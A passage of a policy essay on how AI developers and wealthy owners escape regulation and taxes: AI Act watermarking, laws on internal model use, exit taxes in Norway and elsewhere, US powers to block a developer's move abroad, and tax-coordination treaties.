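In 2026 Anthropic applied a European rule to customers worldwide. Since 2 August the AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them. In July Anthropic became one of around 190 signatories to a code of practice on how to do this. It then began watermarking Claude's text.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark changes how Claude chooses between words that would often work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a description of cold weather. Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding words settle it instead. Readers can't tell the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it. In a simplified example with 200 choices between two equally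 good words, a human author would match the key about 100 times by chance, and Claude would match it far more often.

Anthropic used the watermark in more places than the law required. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it said it still applied the watermark worldwide in December because it did not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region". Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, doubts this explanation because websites routinely block or change features by country. Anthropic itself had switched off two models for everyone outside the United States in June.

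But a developer who knows where a user is may not know where the text will end up. Someone in Texas can have Claude write a press release for readers in Paris, and the AI Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Marking all output is the simplest way to be sure of complying.

Anthropic also watermarks more kinds of text than the EU AI Act requires. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar, but Anthropic's watermark doesn't distinguish between editing and writing. Anthropic replies that the watermark may be too faint to detect in lightly proofread text, because Claude chooses so few of the words.

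American law may explain some of the worldwide marking. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, notes that a very similar Californian law took effect on the same day. That law covers images, video and sound, so it could explain why Anthropic labels those but not why it watermarks text. According to Masnick, Google appears to have watermarked text from its Gemini models before the European rule applied.

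The watermark is still good evidence that a developer will apply a foreign rule to everyone when complying is a small burden and offering separate versions of the product is awkward. Anthropic says that the watermark barely affects speed, adds nothing to the price and does not make the text worse. Some users objected anyway. If the rule had made Claude noticeably worse, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to find a way to limit the watermark to Europe.

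### Models that never leave the company

A sales-based rule may not apply to a model that nobody sells. Suppose a company in a country without AI rules trains a very capable model and lets only its own employees use it, to write software and design the next model. The model has no customers in Europe or California, but it could still harm people there if someone stole its weights or the company lost control of it.

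Developers already use models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A developer's best model may also be worth more inside the company than outside if it speeds up research and helps the company overtake its rivals.

Kwon and Casper explain why internal use can be riskier than a public release. Employees often work with versions that developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Customers, journalists and outside researchers notice when a public model misbehaves, but the government learns about an internal one only if the company or an employee reports it.

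#### Internal use under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not mention internal use by that name, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies. Pistillo goes through the arguments. The act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software and tools that let it do things. It covers systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". A foreign developer that gave staff in its Paris office an internal coding assistant would probably come under the act. The developer might also be covered if it ran the assistant in Texas and sent the results to engineers in Dublin, because they would be using the assistant's output in the EU.

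The act applies to a general-purpose model only when its developer places it on the market. According to Recital 97, one of the act's explanatory passages, a model counts as being on the market, even without a customer, once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers usually have to do this before a model can do useful work.

The recital makes an exception for a model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product for other people and do not affect anyone's rights. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets the exception in the same way. This limit matters because the exception would leave a large gap if it covered frontier models.

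A developer could still argue that the recital goes further than the law itself. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a developer might claim that a model that does AI research qualifies. Pistillo reads the exemption much more narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments more leniently than research to develop a product. On that reading, the exemption would cover a model built to study deception but not one that helps build the next commercial model. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

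These arguments all depend on some link with the EU. If the company uses the model only outside the EU and nobody in the EU uses its output, the act will usually not apply. There may be one exception, because the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others. If the company sells an older model in the EU and relies on its secret model to improve and maintain that older model, the Commission could argue that the secret model is essential to a product on the EU market. However, the Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts.

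#### Internal use under American laws

Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

These duties apply to the developer and to all of its frontier models, including those it does not sell. A foreign company that sells one model in California therefore arguably has to report on a better one that it uses only in its offices abroad. The RAISE Act has nearly identical duties on internal use, but it covers only models with a link to New York, so it would not apply to the model used only abroad.

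| Law or bill | Does it apply if the developer sells the model locally from abroad? | Does it apply if the developer uses the model only inside the company abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Usually not, unless people in the EU use its output or it is essential to a product sold there |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes | Arguably, if the developer sells another model in California |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No |
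| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (not passed) | Yes | Possibly, but its ban on deployment would have no effect |

Even where these laws apply, they require little disclosure. California requires developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines the word. Both states receive summaries instead of the underlying test results and have no independent way to check those summaries. An earlier version of California's bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal use, but the legislature made the summaries confidential.

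Internal models also change faster than companies update their reports. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March its abilities could be very different, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure, and the company itself decides which changes are large enough.

New York requires large developers to register with the state, so officials at least know whom to ask. The federal Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first need to know that a secret model existed. The bill's ban on unapproved deployment would not affect a model that never left the company, and neither would the MONITOR Act's approval requirement for releases.

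#### How a company could use the gap

A company that sold nothing in the United States or Europe would struggle to stay at the frontier, because it would need tens of billions of dollars for chips without revenue from its richest customers. A government or a very wealthy backer might pay instead. A company could more easily stay in regulated markets, sell a weaker model there, and use the income to pay for a stronger one that it kept for itself. It would comply with every rule for the model it sold, while officials might hear nothing about the stronger one.

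A developer could do this without moving, but it would be harder to catch if it moved. A government can search an office or a data centre on its own territory, but it needs permission to send inspectors into a data centre in another country. The United States has resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants, and Kwon and Casper contrast these inspectors' access with how little officials can see of AI companies' internal work.

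Legislatures could respond by requiring anyone selling an AI model locally to report on every frontier model it trains or uses, anywhere in the world, and to let independent inspectors check the reports. The EU similarly charges importers for carbon emitted abroad (see "Agreements between governments that reduced flight"). A developer that valued its European or American customers would have a strong reason to agree. But if the host government refused to admit the inspectors, the developer would have to choose between staying in that country and selling to those customers.

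## Taxes and controls on leaving

Part of premise 6 is that a government acting alone cannot stop people or companies from leaving. Many governments at least try to, using exit barriers, which are taxes, controls or prohibitions triggered by leaving. Rich people who leave mostly face taxes. For frontier developers, controls on exports and payments could matter much more.

### How governments tax people who leave

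Most countries tax a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them, so an owner can escape the tax by moving somewhere that doesn't charge it before selling. To prevent this, some governments impose an exit tax, which treats the shares as if the owner had sold them just before leaving.

Sweden instead keeps taxing people after they leave. A former resident who sells shares within ten years of moving away can owe Swedish tax on the gain, although tax treaties often shorten that period. For the first five years, Sweden also taxes its citizens and former long-term residents as residents unless they can show that they no longer have close ties to the country, such as a home or family there. A founder owes nothing under these rules on the day of departure, but the tax office has to trace sales made abroad, and a founder can avoid the tax on gains by waiting ten years to sell.

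The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, which almost no other country does. Americans can end this only by giving up their citizenship, and those worth $2 million or more then generally owe an exit tax on gains above roughly $900,000. Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook who had moved to Singapore, gave up his citizenship in 2011, months before the company went public. An exit tax covers only gains up to the date of departure, so founders save most by leaving before their company's value rises sharply.

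American tax law treats some companies in a similar way. Under a 2004 law, if an American company creates a new foreign parent and the company's old shareholders own at least 80% of that parent, the United States usually taxes the parent as an American company. The main exception is for groups that already do a lot of business in the parent's country. A frontier developer that moved to Singapore only on paper would therefore probably save no tax.

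### An exit tax bill in Norway

Suppose a Norwegian founder put 1 million kroner into a company and now owns shares worth 104 million (about $10 million). The rules appear in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Response to the request for information on the Norwegian exit tax rules* (2025). The first 3 million kroner of gains is exempt and the rate is 37.84%, so a founder who leaves owes

(104 million − 1 million − 3 million) × 37.84% = 37.84 million kroner.

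The founder can pay at once, in 12 yearly instalments of 3.15 million without interest, or in a single payment after 12 years with interest. If money earns 5% a year, the instalments are worth about 28 million today, so paying in instalments cuts the real cost by about a quarter. A founder who takes dividends from the company has to pay sooner, because up to 70% of each dividend goes towards the exit tax. But if the founder moves back within the 12 years and still owns the shares, Norway cancels the remaining tax and refunds the instalments with interest.

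A founder who stays in Norway would also owe 37.84% on selling the shares, apart from a small allowance, so the exit tax mostly brings forward a tax that the founder might otherwise have put off for decades. It is still 43 times the founder's yearly wealth tax, which would be about 880,000 kroner at the rates and 20% discount on shares that Reuters gives, if the tax office used the same value for the company.

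### How Norway closed the loophole

Norway introduced its exit tax in 2007, but cancelled the bill of anyone who then lived abroad for five years without selling the taxed assets. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Svar på spørsmål til skriftlig besvarelse nr. 896 fra Marie Sneve Martinussen* (2024), an answer to a member of parliament, lists 15.7 billion kroner of exit tax assessed for 2007 to 2018. Of this, 15.5 billion kroner, or nearly 99%, lapsed under the five-year rule.

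The government abolished the five-year rule on 29 November 2022, but owners soon had other ways to avoid the tax. *Uttalelse om langsiktig bærekraft i statsfinansene* (2025), a statement by the government's advisory panel on fiscal policy (Finanspolitikkutvalget), describes them.

| Date of leaving | When the tax was due | How an owner could still avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 November 2022 | On selling within five years | Wait five years, then sell |
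| From then until 20 March 2024 | On selling, however late | Keep the shares and take the money out as dividends, usually taxed at 15% or less in Norway |
| From then until 7 October 2024 | Within 12 years | Take the money out as dividends, then move back before the 12 years end |
| Since 7 October 2024 | Within 12 years, and partly with each dividend | Move back in time with the shares and the company's value intact |

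The government applied the last change from the day of its announcement, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The National Budget 2025* (2024). A later start date would have given owners time to leave first. Finanspolitikkutvalget warns that even a short-lived reversal of the rules could have large consequences, because people would immediately use the opportunity to leave. A government planning to restrict the departure of AI developers would have the same reason to act without notice.

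### Did the new rule keep people in Norway?

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Svar på spørsmål til skriftlig besvarelse nr. 1236 fra stortingsrepresentant Mahmoud Farahmand* (2025) gives figures, with amounts in kroner, for the people who moved away and received an exit tax assessment.

| Year of assessment | Untaxed gains on their shares | Taxable wealth the year before moving | Tax paid the year before moving |
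|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 51 million |
| 2022 | 134.4 billion | 36.1 billion | 805 million |
| 2023 | 42.1 billion | 16.4 billion | 388 million |

The untaxed gains of people who left fell by 69% in the year after the government abolished the five-year rule. The ministry advises caution, because the tax office did not collect these figures for statistical purposes.

The new rule may have persuaded people with large gains to stay. But many of those people may have rushed to leave in 2022 because they expected the government to close the loophole. In that case, departures would have fallen in 2023 even if the rule had persuaded nobody to stay. A single year's total is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, since both predict a fall.

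But departures did not return to their old level. The gains that left in 2023 were more than five times those of 2021. Finanspolitikkutvalget puts the total for 2012 to 2022 at about 180 billion kroner, which leaves roughly 46 billion for the ten years before 2022, and nearly that much left in 2023 alone. Owners still had good reason to go that year because they could postpone the exit tax indefinitely and take dividends in the meantime.

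The years since October 2024 will be a better test of the full exit tax. Researchers could compare owners who have large untaxed gains with equally rich owners whose untaxed gains are small. If the tax deters people, the first group should leave less often for as long as the tax lasts. If it only caused a rush, the difference should fade after a few years. Reuters mentions a forecast that Norway would lose 150 millionaires in 2025, but the forecast comes partly from Henley & Partners, which advises rich people on relocation.

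#### Capital gains tax or wealth tax?

The ministry's figures also suggest that people may have been escaping the tax on their gains more than the wealth tax. At 37.84%, the exit tax on the gains people took abroad in 2022 would be about 51 billion kroner. The same people had taxable wealth of 36 billion, on which a 1.1% wealth tax comes to about 400 million a year. Before the rule changed, moving abroad for five years could therefore save them as much as they would pay in 128 years of wealth tax.

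Tax Journal's *Wealth tax* argues that this much bigger change, rather than the small rise in the wealth tax, explains the departures. The economist Næss reached a similar view in *Don't sow doubt about the tax loophole being closed* (2023). Næss found that people who moved to Switzerland had paid wealth tax on only about 30% of their true wealth, a bigger discount than the richest people who stayed had received. The best strategy for owners was to let untaxed gains build up and leave once somebody proposed closing the loophole.

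But the loophole had been open since 2007, so it can't by itself explain why so many people left in 2022. By the end of that year the government had raised the tax on dividends and share gains from 31.68% to 37.84%, which made escaping it about a fifth more valuable. And 51 billion overstates what owners gained by leaving, because those who stayed could have postponed the tax for many years by keeping profits in their companies. The wealth tax, the dividend tax and fear of a stricter exit tax probably all contributed, so Blandhol's estimate of how strongly rich Norwegians react to a wealth tax likely includes some reaction to the other two.

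A study for Statistics Norway by Grindaker and Vestad (2025), *Latente eierinntekter og skatteforpliktelser på unoterte aksjer i perioden 2011–2022*, found a much smaller reaction in a broader group. Each percentage point of wealth tax raised the departure rate of the richest 1% of households by 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.17 in Sweden. They too caution that owners had an unusually strong reason to leave before 29 November 2022. They calculate that the people who left that year owned 0.76% of all Norwegian household wealth.

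People who left before that date keep the benefit of the five-year rule. *Listen to the tax refugees, bring them home* (Næss, 2025) estimates that Norway will permanently lose about 50 billion kroner if they are still abroad in 2027. Næss suggests exempting them from wealth tax for life if they return, because the state would gain more from their deferred tax than it would give up in wealth tax.

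### Does an exit tax drive founders away sooner?

Blandhol used the model described in "How many wealthy people left" to simulate a tax of 1% on the market value of an entrepreneur's company, due when the entrepreneur moves abroad. Fewer entrepreneurs left, and the wealth tax lost less revenue. The departure tax had the strongest effect on the most productive entrepreneurs, whose companies are worth more relative to their current wealth. Norway's wealth tax rise reduced long-run output by 1.3% without the departure tax, but increased it slightly when the two were combined.

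For the founder in the example, a 1% exit tax would cost about 1 million kroner, little more than a year of wealth tax. Norway's actual exit tax is much larger, but it mostly replaces a tax the founder would have owed anyway, so the two are hard to compare. The simulation also can't show whether an exit tax discourages people from starting companies in Norway, because entrepreneurs in the model inherit their first location from their parents.

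The main objection to Norway's rules is that they encourage founders to leave early. The founder Fredrik Haga warned that entrepreneurs will "leave even before starting their businesses", according to The Local's *How Norway's wealth tax drove out the rich without breaking the bank* (2025). A founder who leaves with shares worth 3 million kroner owes nothing, but would owe nearly 38 million after waiting until they were worth 104 million. An exit barrier on large AI developers could similarly encourage ambitious startups to set up elsewhere, as some Chinese founders may do after Beijing's intervention in the sale of Manus.

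The law firm Wiersholm (2025) adds that Norway does not reduce the bill if the shares later fall in value. If the founder's shares fell from 104 million kroner to 10 million, the tax would be nearly four times their new value. Moving back to Norway before the deadline would cancel the tax, but a founder who has settled abroad may not want to return.

Employees can also owe the tax, since it covers stock options. In its submission *Høyring* (2024), Norway's largest engineers' union, NITO, did not oppose a stricter tax but feared side effects for specialists who move between countries. The government later introduced the 3 million kroner exemption, partly to help these specialists. Norway also taxes only gains made while the owner lived there. A researcher who arrived with shares worth 10 million kroner and left when they were worth 12 million would owe nothing, but would owe about 10 million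 if the shares had risen to 40 million.

European law limits how harsh an exit tax can be. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's response summarises the decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, which Norway normally has to follow as a member of the European Economic Area. A government may tax gains made before departure, but may not demand immediate payment from someone moving to another country in the area. The court has accepted five- and ten-year instalment plans for companies, and has allowed governments to ignore later falls in value. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks Norway's compliance, dropped one complaint about Norway's exit tax in its *Decision of 25 June 2025 closing a complaint case against Norway* (2025), though it had asked the government for a fuller explanation of the rules the same month.

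NHH's *We need an exit tax! How to design it?* describes a panel of experts who all supported an exit tax despite these objections. One argued that without one, paying capital gains tax would become voluntary.

### Why a frontier developer might be unable to leave the United States

A developer that can afford an exit tax can still leave. The government then collects the tax, but the training run it feared takes place abroad. To prevent the run, the government would have to stop the developer from moving.

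Redwood Research argues that the US president could do this under existing law. The argument applies to a developer that wants to escape American control and would therefore have to move its chips, staff, money and models abroad and stop renting from American cloud companies.

The government could begin by restricting exports of chips. The Export Administration Regulations cover advanced AI chips and let the Commerce Department require a licence to send them abroad. Sending chips abroad counts as exporting them even if they don't change owners, so the regulations would still apply to a developer that shipped its machines to its own new building in Britain.

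The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Nearly every step of moving abroad involves such a transaction, including leasing a foreign office, paying a foreign builder and transferring model weights to a foreign company. Neither power requires a new vote in Congress, and people who violate the restrictions can go to prison.

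A developer might try to leave its American assets behind and start again. It would then need chips from Nvidia and TSMC, and a bank willing to risk the bank's own American business. The United States claims control over many foreign-made chips because factories use American equipment and software to make them.

Huawei's experience supports the argument about suppliers. In 2020 the US government extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. It survived with help from Chinese suppliers and the Chinese state, but did not release a new phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip until 2023. A developer that moved to Britain or Canada would have no comparable local chipmaker.

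#### The law as it stands

Redwood Research describes what the government could prohibit, but much of it is currently legal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. It would also have made large American cloud companies keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, and most shipments to close allies again needed no licence.

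The government would therefore have to write a new restriction to stop a developer from moving to Britain. It could do so quickly, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual public consultation and from most ordinary court review. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was also sudden.

The emergency powers are more open to challenge. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 act does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Redwood Research thinks the ruling does not affect the power to block a move, because tariffs are taxes. That is probably right, since the act mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions. But the act also requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and a company leaving because of American politics is not obviously such a threat. Redwood Research expects that powerful AI outside American control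 would count.

The act also exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped the Trump administration from restricting TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information too. The government might then use export controls instead, as the Biden administration planned to.

Judges sometimes reject security arguments, as they did when they blocked the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. But a brief court victory would only help a developer move things that can be moved quickly, such as its weights. A new data centre takes so long to build that the government would have time to appeal or write a better order.

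The government has much less power over people. Redwood Research accepts that its proposed measures probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money. But the United States has restricted what its citizens may do abroad. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence, wherever they live, to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many left their jobs as a result. Applying such a rule to Americans at an AI company in Canada would go much further and might require a new law.

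#### A slow move, or a move to an ally

Redwood Research expects a developer's departure to cause such a public outcry that the president would have to act. But a developer that moved slowly, by putting most of its new chips abroad, might never provoke that outcry. Each step would look like the foreign expansion that American companies already undertake, sometimes with their government's encouragement.

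Redwood Research replies that even a gradual move would probably provoke the government, and that the developer would still depend on American banks, cloud companies and chip suppliers. The second point is stronger. Officials may well miss the moment when ordinary expansion becomes a departure, but the developer would remain vulnerable for as long as it needed new chips. A government could reduce the risk by requiring developers to report how much of their compute is abroad, or by bringing back a requirement to keep a minimum share at home.

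The government might also hesitate to punish a company for moving to a friendly country. Redwood Research suggests that the government could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying the company certain American services. It points out that the United States has pressed allies hard before, for example by making foreign banks disclose Americans' accounts. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them, but the French oil company Total still gave up a large gas project in Iran because it had too much to lose in the United States.

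These cases mostly involved companies that wanted to keep their American business. An ally that wanted a frontier developer badly enough could offer it money, protection from prosecution and state-owned data centres. The ally would still need American permission for most of the chips, but it could threaten to retaliate if refused. The Netherlands, for instance, has leverage through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

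#### A government that chooses not to act

A president can choose not to use these powers. Suppose Congress passed a strict safety rule over the president's objections, and a developer responded by moving abroad. The president might let the developer leave, or threaten to do so to get the rule weakened. The current administration has been more willing than its predecessor to allow chip exports. Redwood Research thinks a departure would be different, because chip sales bring profits to American companies while a departing developer takes its profits elsewhere.

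Congress could make the outcome less dependent on the president by putting the exit barrier in the safety law. For example, the law could prohibit a developer from moving its weights or headquarters abroad without a licence, and specify when officials must refuse one.

A barrier would also trap developers with good reasons to leave. Redwood Research's list of possible motives for leaving includes democratic backsliding and the use of government power against particular companies. If a president demanded that a developer remove its safeguards, powers meant to stop developers from escaping safety rules would also stop it from moving to a country with better rules.

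### Governments without these powers

Premise 6 is therefore probably wrong about the US federal government, provided it wants to stop a developer. China has also shown that it can undo a company's sale and restrict its founders' travel. But few other governments have such leverage. France could tax Mistral's untaxed gains if it left, as EU law requires, but European free-movement law would make it very difficult to stop a move to Germany. If Mistral moved to the United States, France could not prevent it from buying American chips there.

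American states have the least power to tax or restrict departures. Export controls and emergency powers belong to the federal government, so California could not use them to stop OpenAI from moving to Texas. In 1868 the Supreme Court struck down a Nevada tax of one dollar on every person leaving the state by train or stagecoach. The court held that Americans have a right to move around their own country, and that a state that could charge one dollar could also charge a thousand.

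A state can tax former residents on some of the income they earned there before leaving. In 2020 California legislators proposed going further, with a wealth tax that people would have continued to owe in part for up to ten years after they left. The bill failed, so no court decided whether a state may do this. A barrier to AI developers leaving would face the same constitutional doubts. Regulating the models that a departed developer sells to Californians would carry much less legal risk for the state.

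## Agreements between governments that reduced flight

California can't stop a developer from moving to Texas, nor can France stop one from moving to Germany, but the developer gains little by moving if the same rule applies in both places. The second half of premise 6 is that governments cannot agree on such common rules. They have tried several times with taxes, and the EU is now trying with carbon emissions.

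### The bank treaties of 2009

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 (a group of large economies) threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. Within five days every haven had promised to do so. By the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested that claim using confidential data on the bank deposits that each country's residents held in 13 havens. For example, they could compare French deposits in Switzerland, which had a treaty with France, with French deposits in havens without one.

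A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Probably only half of the money belonged to people evading tax, so the evaders may have withdrawn about 22% of theirs. Very little of the withdrawn money went home. Havens held about $2.7 trillion in foreign deposits both before the crackdown and two years later, because people moved money to havens that had signed fewer treaties. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Each additional treaty that a country like France signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in the havens with which it had no treaty.

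A haven could satisfy the G20 by signing 12 treaties, although a complete network between 52 havens and some 220 countries would have needed about 11,000. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which helped nobody collect tax. A haven that stopped at the minimum could also win customers from one that signed more.

The treaties were weak even where they applied. A government could request information only about a named taxpayer, and only if it already had a well-documented suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted it had over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Many depositors probably left their money in place because they were unlikely to be caught.

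### Automatic reporting by banks

In 2014 the OECD published a much stronger replacement, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks in participating countries report their foreign customers' balances and investment income to the local tax office every year, and the tax office passes the information to each customer's home country, even if nobody suspects the customer of evading tax. Governments join through one multilateral agreement, so they don't need thousands of separate treaties. In 2024, tax offices exchanged information on 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025).

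The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, an American law of 2010, required foreign banks to report their American customers and imposed a 30% tax on payments from the United States to banks that refused. Few international banks could afford the tax. Other governments then asked for the same information about their own residents.

Danish data provide the best evidence that the standard works. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched the reports from foreign banks to Danish records of income, wealth and bank transfers. They estimate that exchanging these reports closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, the tax Denmark was losing on undeclared wealth abroad. Some people began declaring their accounts and the tax office caught others, but the largest effect came from people moving money back to Denmark.

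Other countries may do worse. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that poorer countries may struggle to process the reports. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, points out that the amount of wealth held offshore worldwide has not fallen. But Denmark loses little tax revenue from an account in Zurich if the Danish tax authority knows about it.

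#### Where the money went instead

Some owners bought assets that banks don't report. *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025) uses records of British property purchases by foreign companies to show that people replaced financial assets with buildings. Parrinello estimates that about $45 billion moved this way, or 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016.

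Other people with offshore wealth relied on weak reporting. Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man included many customers from participating countries, but the bank itself did not have to report 81% of their wealth. The duty to report it fell on funds, trust companies and other small firms, some of which the customers controlled. Research that Parrinello cites found no response to the standard in havens that enforced it weakly.

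The largest gap in the common reporting standard is the United States, which never joined. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* that the standard reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.5%, or about $45 billion. Deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion around the time the standard took effect. The data don't track individual dollars, so some of that increase may not have come from havens. But according to an earlier draft of the paper, deposits grew 10.9% more in the United States than in other non-haven countries.

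The United States gives other governments some information under its own system, but its banks do not have to identify the people behind accounts in a company's name. This matters most to Latin Americans, who keep 44% of their offshore wealth there. Godar and Vergara (2026) calculate in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that reporting covers 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth on paper, but that coverage drops to 44% if American accounts are in practice secret. The difference is smaller for Europeans and Central Asians, who keep only 13% of their offshore wealth in the United States. The harm a country does by staying out of an agreement therefore depends on how many people already find it a convenient place to keep their wealth.

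### The American estate tax credit

Information exchange required the consent of almost every haven. In the 1920s, when American states were competing for rich residents, Congress found a way to reduce flight without such consent.

In 1924 Florida's voters banned estate taxes (taxes on what a person leaves at death) in the state constitution. Florida wanted to attract wealth from other states, according to the judgment in *Green v. State Ex Rel. Phipps*. Other states feared that states would keep cutting their taxes to compete, and asked Congress for help, according to Cooper in *Interstate Competition and State Death Taxes*.

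There was already a federal estate tax. Heirs who had paid state estate tax could subtract it from their federal bill, up to a limit that Congress raised in 1926 to 80% of that bill. This made the federal tax a backstop tax, which a second government collects when the first charges less than an agreed minimum.

The effect is easiest to see with later rates, which the table applies to a fortune of $1 billion, ignoring exemptions and lower tax bands. In the 1990s, the top federal rate was 55%, and the credit for the largest estates was worth up to 16%. In 2009, the credit had gone, the federal rate was 45%, and heirs could only deduct state tax from the taxable estate.

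| $ million | State with a 16% tax | State with no tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s: state tax | 160 | 0 |
| 1990s: federal tax | 390 | 550 |
| **1990s: total** | **550** | **550** |
| 2009: state tax | 160 | 0 |
| 2009: federal tax | 378 | 450 |
| **2009: total** | **538** | **450** |

While the credit lasted, dying in a state with no estate tax saved the heirs nothing, because the federal government collected the $160 million that the state could have collected itself.

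Florida sued to stop the arrangement and lost in the Supreme Court. In 1930 it amended its constitution again, and in 1931 it voluntarily passed an estate tax equal to the credit, according to the Florida Circuit Court's decision in *Young v. Lewis* (1989). By 2001 every state collected at least the amount of the credit.

A federal tax law of 2001 then phased out the credit, and state taxes tied to the credit fell to zero with it. Florida's was one of them, because the state constitution barred any tax above the credit. Some other states passed new laws to keep their taxes, so for the first time in decades a billionaire's heirs could save a large amount of tax if the billionaire moved to a state without one.

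Moretti and Wilson (2019), in *Taxing Billionaires*, followed the Forbes 400, a yearly list of the richest Americans. After 2001, the number living in states with an estate tax fell by 35% relative to other states. By 2010, 21.4% of those who had lived in a state with the tax had moved to one without it, while only 1.2% had gone the other way. Older billionaires reacted more strongly, which makes it more likely that the estate tax was the reason. The change roughly measures how much flight the credit had prevented.

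Moretti and Wilson also calculated that most states would still gain more from an estate tax than they would lose in income tax from billionaires who left. California was the main exception because its income tax is so high.

### Madrid and Spain's national wealth tax

Spanish regions can set their own wealth tax rates. When Spain brought the tax back in 2011, every region except Madrid charged it. Five years later, Madrid's wealthy population had grown by 10% relative to the other regions, according to Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano in *Paraísos Fiscales, Wealth Taxation, and Mobility*. The smaller tax differences among the other regions had no visible effect on where people lived.

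Many of these moves may have been only on paper. Rich people in Madrid did not have to file a wealth tax return (Public Policy Institute, Portugal, 2025), so the zero rate came with less scrutiny.

The moves raised Madrid's income tax revenue by 5% and reduced the other regions' by about 2.5%. In the published version, *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that the moves cost six times as much in income tax as in wealth tax, and that Madrid could have raised more total revenue by agreeing to a common positive wealth tax rate. It was giving up wealth tax from all its rich residents to attract the income tax of a few more.

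The Spanish government found a way to tax wealth in Madrid without the region's agreement. In December 2022 it introduced a national tax on net wealth above €3 million, from which people can subtract the wealth tax they have paid to their region. If someone owes €480,000 under the national tax and has already paid €400,000 to their region, the national government collects the other €80,000. In Madrid, where the region charged no wealth tax, it collected the whole €480,000.

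The national tax raised €623 million in its first year, nearly 90% of it from Madrid. Madrid challenged the tax in the Constitutional Court and lost in November 2023. Within weeks, the region gave in and changed its own wealth tax so that residents who owed the national tax would pay the region instead. This took one year, compared with seven in Florida.

Even with Spain's national wealth tax, people with smaller fortunes pay no wealth tax in Madrid. Someone with €50 million can still move to Portugal, and the national tax would then cover only their assets linked to Spain.

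### The global minimum tax

No legislature has authority over all countries, but several countries with power over the same company can still create a backstop together. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinationals with at least €750 million in yearly revenue should pay a minimum tax of 15% on their profits in each country.

The software company in the section on tax havens was too small for these rules, so suppose it is ten times as big. Its parent is in country A, which taxes profits at 25%. Its affiliate in the haven, H, has profits of $320 million, pays $40 million in wages and owes H 10% tax, or $32 million. The additional tax is

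top-up = (15% − tax rate paid in the haven) × (profit there − allowance for real activity).

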